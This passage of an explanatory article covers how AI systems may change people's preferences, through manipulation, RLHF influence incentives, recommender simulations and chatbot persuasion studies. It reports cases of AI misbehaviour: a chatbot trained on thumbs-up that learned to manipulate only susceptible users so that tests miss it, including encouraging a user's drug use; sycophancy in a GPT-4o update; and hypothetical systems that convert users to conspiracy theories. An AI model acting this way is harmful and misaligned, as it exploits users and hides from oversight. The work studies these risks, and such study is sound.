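# How Advanced AI Could Change What People Want: Blunt Manipulation, Gradual Shaping and the Ethics of Each

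## What it means for an AI to change someone's preferences

An artificial intelligence (AI) system changes a person's preferences when its influence leads her to want something she would not otherwise have wanted, or to stop wanting something she would otherwise still want. The system might be a recommender, which chooses the videos, posts or products a platform shows each user, or a chatbot that gives advice and keeps people company. Its makers may intend the change or be unaware of it, and many AI researchers have studied the second possibility.

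The worry that AI will change people's preferences owes much to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he considered the algorithms that social media companies design to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. Russell argued that such an algorithm does better by making users more predictable than by only learning what they like, because it can then show them items they are likely to click on. People with more extreme political views, he added, tend to be more predictable. On his account, the algorithm learns to modify its environment, which is "the user's mind". Ashton and Franklin (2022) say that this passage prompted their paper, *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll,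 Dragan and colleagues (2022) directly studied the incentive for a recommender that optimises over a long period to shift users' preferences so that they are easier to satisfy.

Russell wrote as if this were already happening, which is a bolder claim. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing ...*, an April 2021 question on the Effective Altruism Forum, one of his readers accepted that it was possible in principle but doubted that it was happening. The reader argued that making people predictable is hard, and that what an algorithm gained from it would be negligible compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. Besides, introducing someone to a new channel gives her information, which is not the same as changing what she wants.

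### Preferences, beliefs, values and behaviour

Suppose Ruth eats meat most days and has an AI assistant that plans her meals, writes her shopping list and talks with her in the evenings. Under its influence, she comes to prefer not to eat meat. What exactly has changed?

A preference is a ranking of one option over another. Ruth prefers beef stew to lentil stew, and she believes there is beef in the freezer. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes beliefs, which describe the world, from preferences and desires, which aim at making the world a certain way and which it groups together as conative states. It counts as a preference any mental process, conscious or automatic, that produces a liking or a disliking, so Ruth's habit of reaching for the bacon qualifies as much as her considered opinion of steak. This broad definition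 is useful because an AI system could work on her habits for months without ever engaging her opinions.

Information can change how someone ranks their options without changing their deeper preferences. If the assistant tells Ruth that the mince in her fridge has salmonella in it, she will want something else for dinner, but only because she already wanted to avoid food poisoning. This is a derived preference change. A fundamental change alters a preference that doesn't rest on any other preference. The two can be hard to tell apart. Footage from a slaughterhouse might teach Ruth a fact that bears on concerns she already had, or it might give her a new concern for animals.

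Values are more basic than most preferences. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz in treating values as guiding principles that hold across situations and shape how a person judges many things. If Ruth valued kindness to animals, for example, that would affect which shoes she bought and whether she went to the zoo, as well as what she ate for dinner. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which a ranking of options alone does not capture. Ruth might give up meat out of kindness, thrift or vanity, and her choice of dinner would look the same in each case.

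Values are stable by definition, so a brief shift in what someone reports is not a change in their values. In the experiment in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), talking with an AI for at most ten minutes moved participants' reported priorities toward personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points, compared with a control condition without interaction. The shift had receded by the next task.

Sharma and colleagues show how beliefs, values and actions can go wrong separately, using the example of a woman deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is degraded scrubland. It could distort her values by pressuring her, without her noticing, into putting economic needs ahead of the environment. Or it could draft a public comment that misstates her position, in which case only her action would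 go wrong.

An observer can see what people choose and has to infer what they want. Economists call preferences inferred this way revealed preferences, and recommenders learn about their users in much the same way. The inference is unreliable. If Ruth's shopping list has had no meat on it since March, she may have lost the taste for it, the assistant may have stopped offering it, or she may be short of money. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that, without normative assumptions, nobody can work out from observation both what an agent prefers and how rational it is. Asking Ruth yields her stated preferences, which depend on her honesty and the wording of the question.

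Behaviour also affects preferences. Ashton and Franklin mention an experiment in which researchers secretly altered participants' answers about their own preferences, and participants often changed their views to match the false record. A company that tries to change only what people do may therefore also change what they want. Ashton and Franklin complain that practitioners openly accept behaviour change but don't acknowledge preference change. If a platform's users seem increasingly satisfied, that doesn't show whether the platform has served them well or changed their preferences to match what it offers.

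People also have preferences about their own preferences, called meta-preferences. Someone with a racist instinct may want to lose it, and Ruth may want to crave meat less. Meta-preferences can also concern how a preference changes. Ruth might welcome losing her craving but still object if the assistant tricked her out of it. Franklin and colleagues consider meta-preferences necessary to any ethics of preference change, though they think a weak one should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. They distinguish preference change in general, which happens to everybody, from permissible preference change and from preference manipulation. Following the philosopher Ben Colburn, they accept learning and the deliberate shaping of one's own character, but reject subliminal techniques, which leave a person unable to understand why she has a preference. They leave the boundary between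 these clear cases to future research.

### Persuasion, nudges, deception, coercion and manipulation

Manipulation is related to several other kinds of influence, most of them easier to define. Rational persuasion gives Ruth reasons that she can weigh and dispute, as when the assistant explains how meat affects her cholesterol and the climate. Coercion leaves her only one acceptable option, as when the assistant refuses to order any groceries until she takes the meat off the list. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that coercion leaves a person's capacity to decide intact and even relies on it, since she has to see that only one acceptable option remains. Deception means intentionally causing someone to believe what the deceiver takes to be false, for instance that the butcher has closed. A nudge, a term from Richard Thaler and Cass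 Sunstein, is a deliberate and subtle influence that steers people toward better choices without forbidding anything, as when the assistant lists the lentils above the beef.

Philosophers disagree about whether nudges are manipulative. Defenders of nudges say that some dish has to come first on any menu, so choosing the order on purpose cannot be manipulative. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) gives a good reply. Passengers on a crowded subway car cannot avoid bumping into one another, but that does not entitle a man on his way to a job interview to deliberately bump a rival candidate out of the door.

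The entry sorts most definitions of manipulation into three accounts. The bypassing account holds that manipulation influences people without engaging their rational deliberation, and many versions add that this happens because people don't notice the influence. The trickery account holds that the manipulator leads someone into a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, misplaced guilt or too much attention to something minor. The pressure account places manipulation between persuasion and coercion. On this account, the manipulator makes refusing worse for the other person, but not so bad that nobody could reasonably refuse. All three accounts face counterexamples. A teenager who nags for a phone does so openly and tricks no one, and misdirection can work without pressure.

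Some philosophers define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, but this doesn't explain what the two have in common. A workable definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses or corrupts a person's reasoning instead of engaging it. This definition covers both guilt trips and lies, but it won't settle every case. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

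### Four features of manipulation by AI

Software may manipulate people even when no one meant it to. Carroll and colleagues describe such manipulation by four features (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and find difficulties with each.

A system has an influence incentive when influencing a person raises the score it receives in training. Suppose the developer scores Ruth's assistant by how highly she rates her dinners, and suppose that lentils are harder to ruin than steak. The assistant would then score higher if Ruth came to like lentils, so it has an influence incentive whatever its developer intended. In causal diagrams, researchers draw this incentive as a path from the system's action, through Ruth's tastes, to the system's score. The incentive is not sufficient for manipulation, since the system may never learn to act on it. It is not necessary either, since an untrained system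 with random outputs could, with a tiny probability, manipulate someone perfectly.

Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends an effect if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. This definition makes no claim about the system's inner life. One proposal they review counts an action as intentional if the system performed it, could have done something else, and estimated that no other option would have better consequences. Checking this requires access to the system's estimate, which nobody can simply look up in a language model (the kind of system behind today's chatbots). But a definition without intent would include accidents, such as a harmful action that a system takes once while trying things out.

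Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. If Ruth knows about the influence, they call it persuasion when she meaningfully assents and coercion when she does not. This division is too neat, because guilt trips are manipulation in the ordinary sense of the word and are seldom secret. Suppose the assistant laments the poor calves every evening, and Ruth notices, resents it and finally gives in. Their scheme would class this as coercion, although she kept every option she had.

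Later work has nonetheless adopted the requirement. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulative behaviour in language models, includes covertness in its definition of manipulation, citing Carroll and colleagues, yet it also lists coercion as a manipulative tactic. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses the safer wording that manipulation "often operates covertly". It is also unclear what a person must be unaware of. Ruth might not know that an AI is choosing her recipes, or she might know that but not how it chooses or how its makers trained it.

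On one proposal, an action harms someone if she would have been better off on balance without it. To apply this to an AI that changes someone's preferences, we have to compare her new preferences with those she would have had without it. Her original preferences are the wrong baseline because people change anyway; Ruth's friends might have persuaded her to give up meat even if her recipe assistant had not. "Without the AI" is also ambiguous, since it could mean with a competitor's assistant, with one that picks recipes at random, or with none. Even if the baseline were settled, a cattle farmer and an animal advocate would still disagree about whether Ruth is worse off. Some researchers avoid this dispute by classing all intentional influence as manipulative. But that would include a program that puts maths exercises in a helpful order, which has to influence students to be useful.

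### Speed and secrecy

How fast a change comes and whether the person knows about it are separate questions, so a change can be both gradual and covert. Blunt manipulation aims at a large change through one or a few strong interventions. Gradual shaping is a large change that comes from many small influences, and it may or may not be manipulative. Influence is covert when the person is unaware of its existence, aim or method. Ruth's story therefore has four versions, because the change can be fast or slow and, in either case, covert or open.

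| | Ruth knows | Ruth does not know |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden** | The assistant announces that it will try to talk her out of eating meat. It spends one evening on arguments and slaughterhouse footage, and she goes to bed not wanting meat. | Ruth's father has just had a heart attack. In one long, consoling conversation the assistant ties her fear to the meat in her kitchen, and never lets on that this is its aim. |
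| **Slow** | Ruth agrees to a plan for the year. Each month the assistant suggests one more meatless dinner and tells her why, and she can stop whenever she likes. | For a year the assistant puts meat dishes a little lower on the list, gives them duller photographs and praises her bean stews more warmly. Ruth thinks that she has simply gone off meat. |

Ruth ends up with the same preference in every case. The conversation about her father is blunt manipulation. The open evening may be plain persuasion if the footage is representative and she can argue back, but if the assistant spends the evening calling her a murderer, it is manipulating her openly. The agreed plan and the doctored menu are both gradual shaping, but only the menu is manipulative, even though many of its steps would pass as nudges on their own. Philosophers of free will usually use "manipulation" to mean the wholesale reprogramming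 of a mind by neural engineering or brainwashing. None of these cases is close to that, since Ruth keeps her politics and her sense of humour.

Fast influence may also escape notice in real cases. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) cautions that users might not be aware of the influence. Slow influence is probably easier to keep secret, and Carroll and colleagues warn that subtle behaviour over a long period might go undetected unless someone monitors for it. But this is a tendency, and the agreed plan is an exception.

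Both scales have intermediate cases. Ruth may see that the lentils always come first but not know why, or she may know that the assistant is steering her away from meat but not notice that it does so through praise. Speed here depends on the number and strength of the interventions, not on how much time passes. One conversation in January might influence her until June, but it would still be one intervention.

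Gradual shaping doesn't need a planner either. Sharma and colleagues describe how small distortions compound. A person acts on a judgement that is not quite her own, her circumstances come to reflect it, and over time she may drift away from what she truly values without realising it. After a year of the doctored menu, Ruth has a freezer full of beans and no longer walks past the butcher. Nobody, including her assistant's developer, may have decided that she should stop eating meat.

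## Why a system trained on human approval may learn to change people

Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system tries actions, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring actions become more likely. A recommender's reward is usually a measure of engagement, such as a click. A chatbot's reward often comes from people who compare its answers or press a thumbs-up button, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In both cases, the score depends on a person's reaction. The system can raise the score by serving the person better or by changing the person to react better to what it already does, and the training procedure does not distinguish between the two.

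Carroll and colleagues defined the influence incentive only informally in their 2023 work on manipulation. In 2024, Carroll and a different group of co-authors defined it mathematically, which makes it possible to work out when a system benefits from changing a person.

### A model in which the person can change

Researchers usually describe this kind of training as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, a rule for how each action moves the world from one state to the next, and a reward function that scores every move. The system searches for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total reward. Using one reward function to represent what Ruth wants means assuming that her wants won't change along the way.

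*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. Its model, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), adds the person's cognitive state, which includes everything about her that affects how she would score an action. Each action can change her as well as the world. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so she may give the same event a high score one year and a low score the next.

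In symbols, a DR-MDP is a tuple ⟨S, Θ, A, T, Rθ⟩, where:

- S is the set of states of the world, and s is one of them.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in, and θ is one of them.
- A is the set of actions open to the system, and a is one of them.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) is the probability that the world and the person will be in states sₜ₊₁ and θₜ₊₁ at the next step, given where both are now and what the system does.
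- Rθ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to the move from sₜ to sₜ₊₁ by action aₜ. There is one such function for every θ.

A person in one cognitive state can also rate what happens to her in another. For example, most sober people already have a view on whether their friends should let them drive home drunk.

The cognitive state includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences in the ordinary sense. If Ruth rates the next recipe more kindly because she has had a good lunch, her θ has changed, though her preferences may not have. Carroll and colleagues accept this because the methods AI systems use to learn what people want also pick up moods, cravings and mistakes. Their results therefore apply to preference change, but some of what they call a changed reward function would be too slight to count as a change in preferences.

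A person's mind is part of the world, so θ could be included in s, with a single reward function covering both. The paper proves that once a designer has settled how to score a whole course of events, an ordinary Markov decision process can express the same goal, provided that its states record the full history. But the designer still has to decide whether to use the scores of the person as she was, as she is now or as she will be, and moving θ into s doesn't make that decision easier.

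### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

The paper's main example has one person, Bob, and a system with two actions. At each step, the system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or it can do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob scores exposure at −100 and doing nothing at 10, while converted Bob scores exposure at +100 and doing nothing at −100. The two values for doing nothing come from another example in the paper with the same mathematical structure.

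Suppose the system maximises what the paper calls real-time reward, in which Bob scores each step according to his cognitive state at that step:

Σ Rθₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to H − 1,

where H is the optimisation horizon, the number of steps the system takes into account. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning do roughly this, since they count each click when it happens.

Natural Bob hates the first exposure, so the system loses 100. By the second step Bob is a conspiracy theorist, and the system gains 100, which cancels the loss. On the third step it gains another 100, for a net total of 100.

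| Steps counted (H) | Total from doing nothing | Total from exposing Bob at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H and constant exposure earns 100H − 200, so exposure wins whenever H is three or more. (An appendix table in the paper has exposure winning from two steps, but with these scores it takes three.) The system would convert Bob because his approval after the change outweighs his earlier objections in the total score, even though nobody told it to convert him and its objective doesn't mention his beliefs.

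Even accurate scores would show that the system has made Bob better off only if scores can be added up across time and a point from converted Bob is worth the same as a point from natural Bob. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. One could also reply that if natural Bob minds being converted for life, he should score the first exposure far below −100, and lower still the longer the horizon. Carroll and colleagues answer that converted Bob could then raise his own scores to compensate, natural Bob could lower his again, and the two would never settle. Natural Bob therefore cannot protect himself through the scores he reports as long as converted Bob can report scores too.

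The paper's second example makes it less attractive to say that only natural Bob should count. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana scores the nudge at −100, while energised Diana scores it at +100. Her numbers are the same as Bob's, yet many people would think the trainer should nudge her. A formula that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike. Carroll and colleagues call such settings normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

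### When changing someone pays in the long run

The paper's baseline is the course Bob's cognitive states would have taken if the system had always done nothing. A policy influences him if it makes some other course more or less likely, and an objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy does this. This definition is broader than the one based on causal diagrams because it includes side effects. If a developer rewarded a system only for acting at random, and the random behaviour happened to unsettle its users, the objective would count as creating an influence incentive even though the reward did not depend on the users.

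Theorem 1 of the paper gives a condition under which real-time reward must create such an incentive. Suppose a person can have only two reward functions, chance plays no part in what follows the system's actions, and a particular action moves her irreversibly from her original reward function to the new one. The condition compares the highest long-run average reward per step the system could earn without ever changing her, scored by her original reward function, with the average it could earn after changing her, scored by the new one. If the average after the change is higher, every optimal policy will change her over a long enough horizon.

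The reason is that the system loses points once, when it changes the person, and gains points at every later step. Bob's case falls slightly outside the theorem, since he recovers if the system stops, but the arithmetic is similar. Converting him lowers the score by 110 on the first step (−100 instead of +10) and raises it by 90 on each step after that (+100 instead of +10), so two further steps more than make up the loss. Unsettlingly, the theorem's condition does not depend on the size of the initial loss. If natural Bob scored his conversion at −1,000,000, the system would still have a higher total by step 11,113 than if it had left him alone, and at fifty videos a day he would reach that step in under eight months.

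The theorem doesn't imply that any particular recommender will do this. The "long enough" horizon it requires may be longer than any developers use, real people change in more than one way and sometimes change back, and a system has to find a higher-reward policy before it can follow it. Carroll and colleagues also assume that they know the person's reward functions and how they change, which nobody knows for real users. Their examples show only that such cases can exist. Still, the theorem's condition is fairly ordinary, since it requires only that some altered version of the user would be easier to please.

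### Why neither a short nor a long horizon is safe

It seems to follow that developers should keep horizons short, as some researchers had recommended. Others had found influence incentives even in systems that look only one step ahead, or had argued that a longer horizon can remove some incentives. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these findings by separating three effects of the horizon.

The training horizon limits which kinds of influence a system can learn. If it takes twenty steps to teach someone a difficult idea, or to wear down her resistance to one, a system trained on ten-step episodes never completes the plan and so cannot be rewarded for it. The horizon also determines whether influence has time to produce enough reward to be worthwhile. In Bob's case, the system could convert him in one step, but doing so raised its total reward only when it counted three steps.

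The third effect runs the other way, because planning over a longer horizon can take account of harms that a shorter one misses. The paper's example is clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click now but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, so she clicks less later. A recommender that looks only one step ahead serves clickbait every time, while one that looks further ahead and replans at every step serves proper news, because it accounts for the later drop in clicks. According to the paper, YouTube tried longer horizons partly to get rid of clickbait, and succeeded. But if the training episode has a fixed end, the incentive to serve clickbait returns at the last step. With two steps to go, the best plan is news followed by clickbait, because after that there are no later clicks to lose.

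All three effects can occur in one case. The paper's appendix gives an example in which influence takes two steps to set up, loses 10 points on each, and then yields 9 points, then 8, then 7, and so on as it wears off. Doing nothing yields 1 point per step. With a horizon of one step, the system cannot influence the person at all. With a horizon of two to five steps it can, but doing so lowers its score. Influence is optimal from six to fifteen steps and suboptimal again from sixteen onwards. Lengthening the horizon from five steps to ten would therefore introduce the problem, and lengthening it further to twenty would remove it. A real platform contains many kinds of influence, each with its own thresholds. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender whose developer lengthens the horizon to stop clickbait, which then allows the system to discover how to form addictions.

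Chatbots face a further difficulty because raters judge an answer after they have read it. The paper compares standard RLHF to an objective called final reward, in which the person's last cognitive state is used to score everything that came before. Under this objective, Bob's first −100 never counts. If the system exposes him once and then asks for a rating, converted Bob gives it 100, while natural Bob gives it 10 for doing nothing, so influence is optimal at a horizon of one. The comparison with RLHF is loose and depends on idealised assumptions, but it fits flattering or falsely authoritative answers, which influence the rater before she rates them.

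In another of the paper's examples, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any requests she makes for unhealthy food. The developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health leads to more satisfaction than continually encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her, and she goes back to fast food without guilt. She ends up sincerely satisfied, so any survey of her satisfaction would show a success.

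### What the horizon implies for blunt and gradual influence

Blunt manipulation takes few steps, so it can increase approval within almost any time horizon. Gradual shaping can be a deliberate strategy, in which the system mildly displeases the user for months to make them more agreeable later. This requires a horizon long enough to include all those months and some of the approval that follows. Shortening the horizon therefore rules out deliberate gradual shaping first, and blunt manipulation last or not at all.

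Suppose Bob could also be converted gently, over ten steps that each scored 0, after which he scored every step at +100. The blunt route becomes worthwhile at step three, and the gentle one only at step twelve. Over any horizon long enough for the gentle route to finish, the blunt route scores 800 points more in total, because Bob starts enjoying himself sooner. The gentle route wins only if the first blunt exposure scores below −900, or if bluntness would make Bob delete the app. So this objective doesn't favor subtlety in itself. A system trained on it would learn to go slowly where people punish force by leaving or complaining, and would otherwise learn to be blunt.

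Gradual shaping does not always require a long horizon. If each gentle step scored 11 instead of 0, it would immediately score better than doing nothing, and a system that looked only one step ahead would take all ten steps, regardless of where they led. Ruth's doctored menu might work like this. If she rates her dinner slightly higher whenever the assistant puts lentils at the top of the list, then an assistant that maximises only tonight's rating will keep putting them there, and by the end of the year her tastes may have moved a long way. A short horizon prevents a system from accepting lower scores now to get higher ones later, but it cannot prevent a gradual change in which each step raises the score immediately.

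The paper's appendix gives an example of habit changing a person's taste, set in a version of *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game. A human player and a robot make soup. Each dish is worth 25 points and takes three deliveries of onions and one of a plate. The player also enjoys some jobs more than others. Her taste for delivering onions, θ, runs from 0 to 1, and each onion she delivers moves it halfway to 1, so a taste that starts at 0 rises to a half, then three quarters, then seven eighths. Because each dish needs more onions than plates, a player who loves onions gets up to 2 points more from it than one who loves plates. A robot that maximises her real-time reward therefore has an incentive to stand in front of the plates until she gives up and starts delivering onions. The robot can change her taste this way without arguing with her, because she will come to like the job by doing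 it.

The developer decides what counts as a step, such as a single reply, a conversation or a day. If it is a conversation, forty carefully sequenced replies count as one intervention, so setting the horizon to one step does not rule out gradual influence within that conversation.

### Treating preferences as fixed does not solve the problem

Perhaps the problem is that these systems count the approval of people they have already changed. A designer might instead build an AI that treats human preferences as fixed facts to discover, which it cannot affect. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Heroin model* that such a system could still act as though it were manipulating people.

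His imaginary AI makes a single decision, whether to force heroin on a human. Afterwards the human can seek out heroin strongly or mildly, be indifferent, or avoid it mildly or strongly, and the AI treats his response as evidence of what he wants. In fact, the human will desperately seek more heroin if it has been forced on him, and will mildly avoid it otherwise. The AI starts with a sensible prior belief that people regard heroin as bad. It considers five simple preferences, from strongly for to strongly against, as well as conditional ones, such as wanting heroin only if one has been given it. It also assumes that the human is rational, so his behavior reflects what he wants.

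While the AI has little information about people, it infers that heroin is probably unwelcome and leaves the human alone. Then it learns exactly how humans behave. Because it assumes that humans are rational, the only hypothesis that still fits is that the human strongly prefers heroin if it is forced on him and mildly prefers to avoid it if it is not. Forcing the heroin on him would satisfy the stronger preference, so the AI does it. Under its hypothesis, this respects a preference the man already had, but any observer would say that the AI had replaced his preferences with ones that were easier to satisfy.

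The mistake is assuming that people are rational. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that the AI cannot test this assumption by watching people, because any behaviour is rational given a sufficiently complicated preference. More data makes the AI treat the human worse, even though it predicts his behaviour better.

A commenter on the post objected that the argument depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. The man would behave the same way after the injection whether he enjoyed heroin a great deal or was 1,000 points worse off but still wanted more, and an AI that assumed the second would leave him alone. Addicts also aren't obviously easy to satisfy, since they may want twice as much heroin as the AI can supply. Armstrong agreed that the model needs a common scale for different preferences, and explained that he had meant the AI to treat strenuous seeking as a sign of high reward.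 He also thought that replacing a person's hopes for art and meaning with a single craving makes him easier to satisfy. The objection shows that an AI that treats preferences as fixed won't necessarily reach this result. It is less reassuring about recommenders, because their designers already make the assumption Armstrong needs, that a user who keeps coming back is getting what she wants.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a recommender to see how harmful that assumption could be. Each day it chose one of 1,000 videos for a user and earned a point if she watched to the end. Her chance of finishing depended equally on how well the video matched her preferences and how well it matched her weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. Her benefit depended only on the match with her preferences, and was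 negative if she would have been better off doing something else. A recommender with full information about her got her to finish about 77% of its videos and left her with an average benefit of about −2.4. One that chose the video she would most enjoy got her to finish only 46%, but her average benefit was about +3.

One recommender was scored on finished videos and started with information only about the user's preferences. It harmed her less than other recommenders with the same goal, but she would still have been better off doing something else. The harm grew as it learned her weaknesses from what she watched. Gorman and Armstrong built the equal weighting into the model, so we can infer little about real platforms from the size of the gap. The users' preferences never changed, so the simulation illustrates an earlier stage of the same problem, in which a system scored on behaviour learns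 to get that behaviour without satisfying the person.

### Do real systems act on these incentives?

A chatbot trained on human approval can learn to seek it by harmful means. In a talk, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) described an experiment in which he and his colleagues took a safety-trained model and trained it further to get a thumbs-up from users. Its reward went up, but it also began, very rarely, to behave in ways that its safety training should have ruled out. One user, Pedro, had a methamphetamine addiction that was recorded in the system's memory, and the model encouraged him to take the drug.

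Another language model played Pedro and the other users and gave the ratings. The finding that has held up best is that the trained model manipulated selectively. Even when only about 2% of the users would reward manipulation, it learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly, so standard tests could easily miss the manipulation. Filtering out bad examples during training helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others. The experiment is limited evidence of preference change, though, because Pedro already craved the drug and the model earned its thumbs-up by going along with the craving. That is closer to Gorman and Armstrong's exploited weaknesses than to Bob's conversion.

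Something similar happened with real users six months after the talk, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update came out on 25 April 2025, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The model had become sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users in small trials liked it, and OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy.

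OpenAI had changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its account how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. Still, this is the sort of failure we would expect from the clickbait example, and OpenAI's first explanation was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That is a reasonable remedy for flattery that people tire of. But it also lengthens the period over which a system is rewarded for satisfying users, and it wouldn't rule out what happened to Alice, who was satisfied in the long term.

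The episode showed that approval can change a model. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that the model can then change people. In the study, eleven leading models affirmed users' actions about 50% more than humans did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, people who talked with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Wanting to make amends is a preference in the ordinary sense, so the answers that earned approval also shifted what people wanted to do.

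The experiments measured the effect on people and the ratings they gave, but did not train a model on those ratings. The pattern seems much the same in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2026 that users gave higher approval to conversations with more potential to distort their judgement. A developer who trains on such ratings without correcting for this will reward the model for distorting users' judgement.

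## How a single strong intervention changes preferences, and how well it works

The bluntest ways of changing what someone wants bypass persuasion. A drug could do it, as in Armstrong's example of the AI that forces heroin on a man, and in principle so could a device that altered the brain directly. These methods don't present the person with any idea she could consider and reject. Intense propaganda is less extreme because it works through what people hear and feel. The propagandist drowns out other voices, repeats one message and ties it to fear or pride. A campaign that lasts for months consists of many influences and begins to resemble gradual shaping.

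Five groups of researchers have measured how much a chatbot can change people's minds in one conversation. They found large changes, often without any obvious trick, but mostly in opinions about policies, products or general claims. The evidence that one conversation can change a person's values is much weaker.

### What a chatbot can do in one conversation

A chatbot meant to change someone's mind can deceive them, pressure them emotionally, or argue one side while hiding its aim. Suppose a lentil company has paid for Ruth's assistant. The assistant could lie to her or make her feel guilty. It could also give her only true facts about the harms of meat, leaving out the facts about iron and its sponsor's name.

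In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) looked for eight kinds of manipulative cue. False promises and false urgency are deceptive. Appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and pressure to conform work on the emotions. The other three are maligning an out-group, casting doubt on the people and institutions around a person, and casting doubt on the person's own perception. These three leave the person with fewer sources to check the chatbot against.

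One-sided argument is not on the list, and it is harder to classify. A barrister also argues one side, but the jury knows which side she is on and hears from her opponent. Ruth thinks she is getting advice, so she gives the assistant's facts more weight than she would give the same facts in an advertisement. Even if everything the assistant says is true, it has misled her about what kind of conversation she is having.

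### Steering people with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary decisions. Some chose a product to buy, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to handle an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. For the purchases, the harmful options were a product that might not exist, one that cost more than the buyer could afford, and one with a low price but an expensive subscription. Participants rated the options, talked with an AI agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

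All the agents ran on GPT-4o. One was neutral and tried to help, a second had the hidden aim of steering people towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same aim plus a list of established manipulation tactics. In the decisions about purchases, participants switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the second agent, 59.6% with the third and 28.3% with the neutral one. In the emotional decisions, the rates were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%, respectively. For purchases, the paper's abstract gives 62.3% for the second agent and 35.8% for the neutral one, but the gap is large on either set of figures.

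The manipulative agents' hidden aim also made their advice less helpful. They led participants to switch to the best purchase in about 5% of cases, compared with 31.7% for the neutral agent.

These are changes in preferences, but shallow ones. The participants chose for an imaginary buyer whose needs and budget the researchers had specified, and they had no money at stake. If someone came to prefer the cheap tracker because the agent made her overlook the subscription fee, that would be a derived preference change, and correcting her beliefs might be enough to reverse it.

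Sabour and colleagues found that giving an AI agent a list of manipulation tactics did not raise the rate of harmful choices, and concluded that a hidden objective alone is enough to sway people. That conclusion is too strong, because the researchers also gave the agent without the list each participant's personality traits, told it to consider the person's vulnerabilities, and promised it points for steering them to a harmful option. The result suggests that GPT-4o could already manipulate people without a list. It doesn't show how well a hidden objective works without manipulation.

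### A model's tendency to manipulate and its success

The DeepMind study came closer to separating a hidden aim from manipulative tactics. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish a model's propensity (how often it uses manipulative cues) from its efficacy (how often people change after talking with it). They ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

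About a third of the participants talked with a model that had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative cues, which the researchers call explicit steering. Another third talked with a model under non-explicit steering, which also had a covert goal but was not instructed to manipulate and was told not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The remaining participants read information cards. Because the cards also favoured one side, the experiments compared the effect of a one-sided conversation with that of one-sided reading, rather than with no influence at all.

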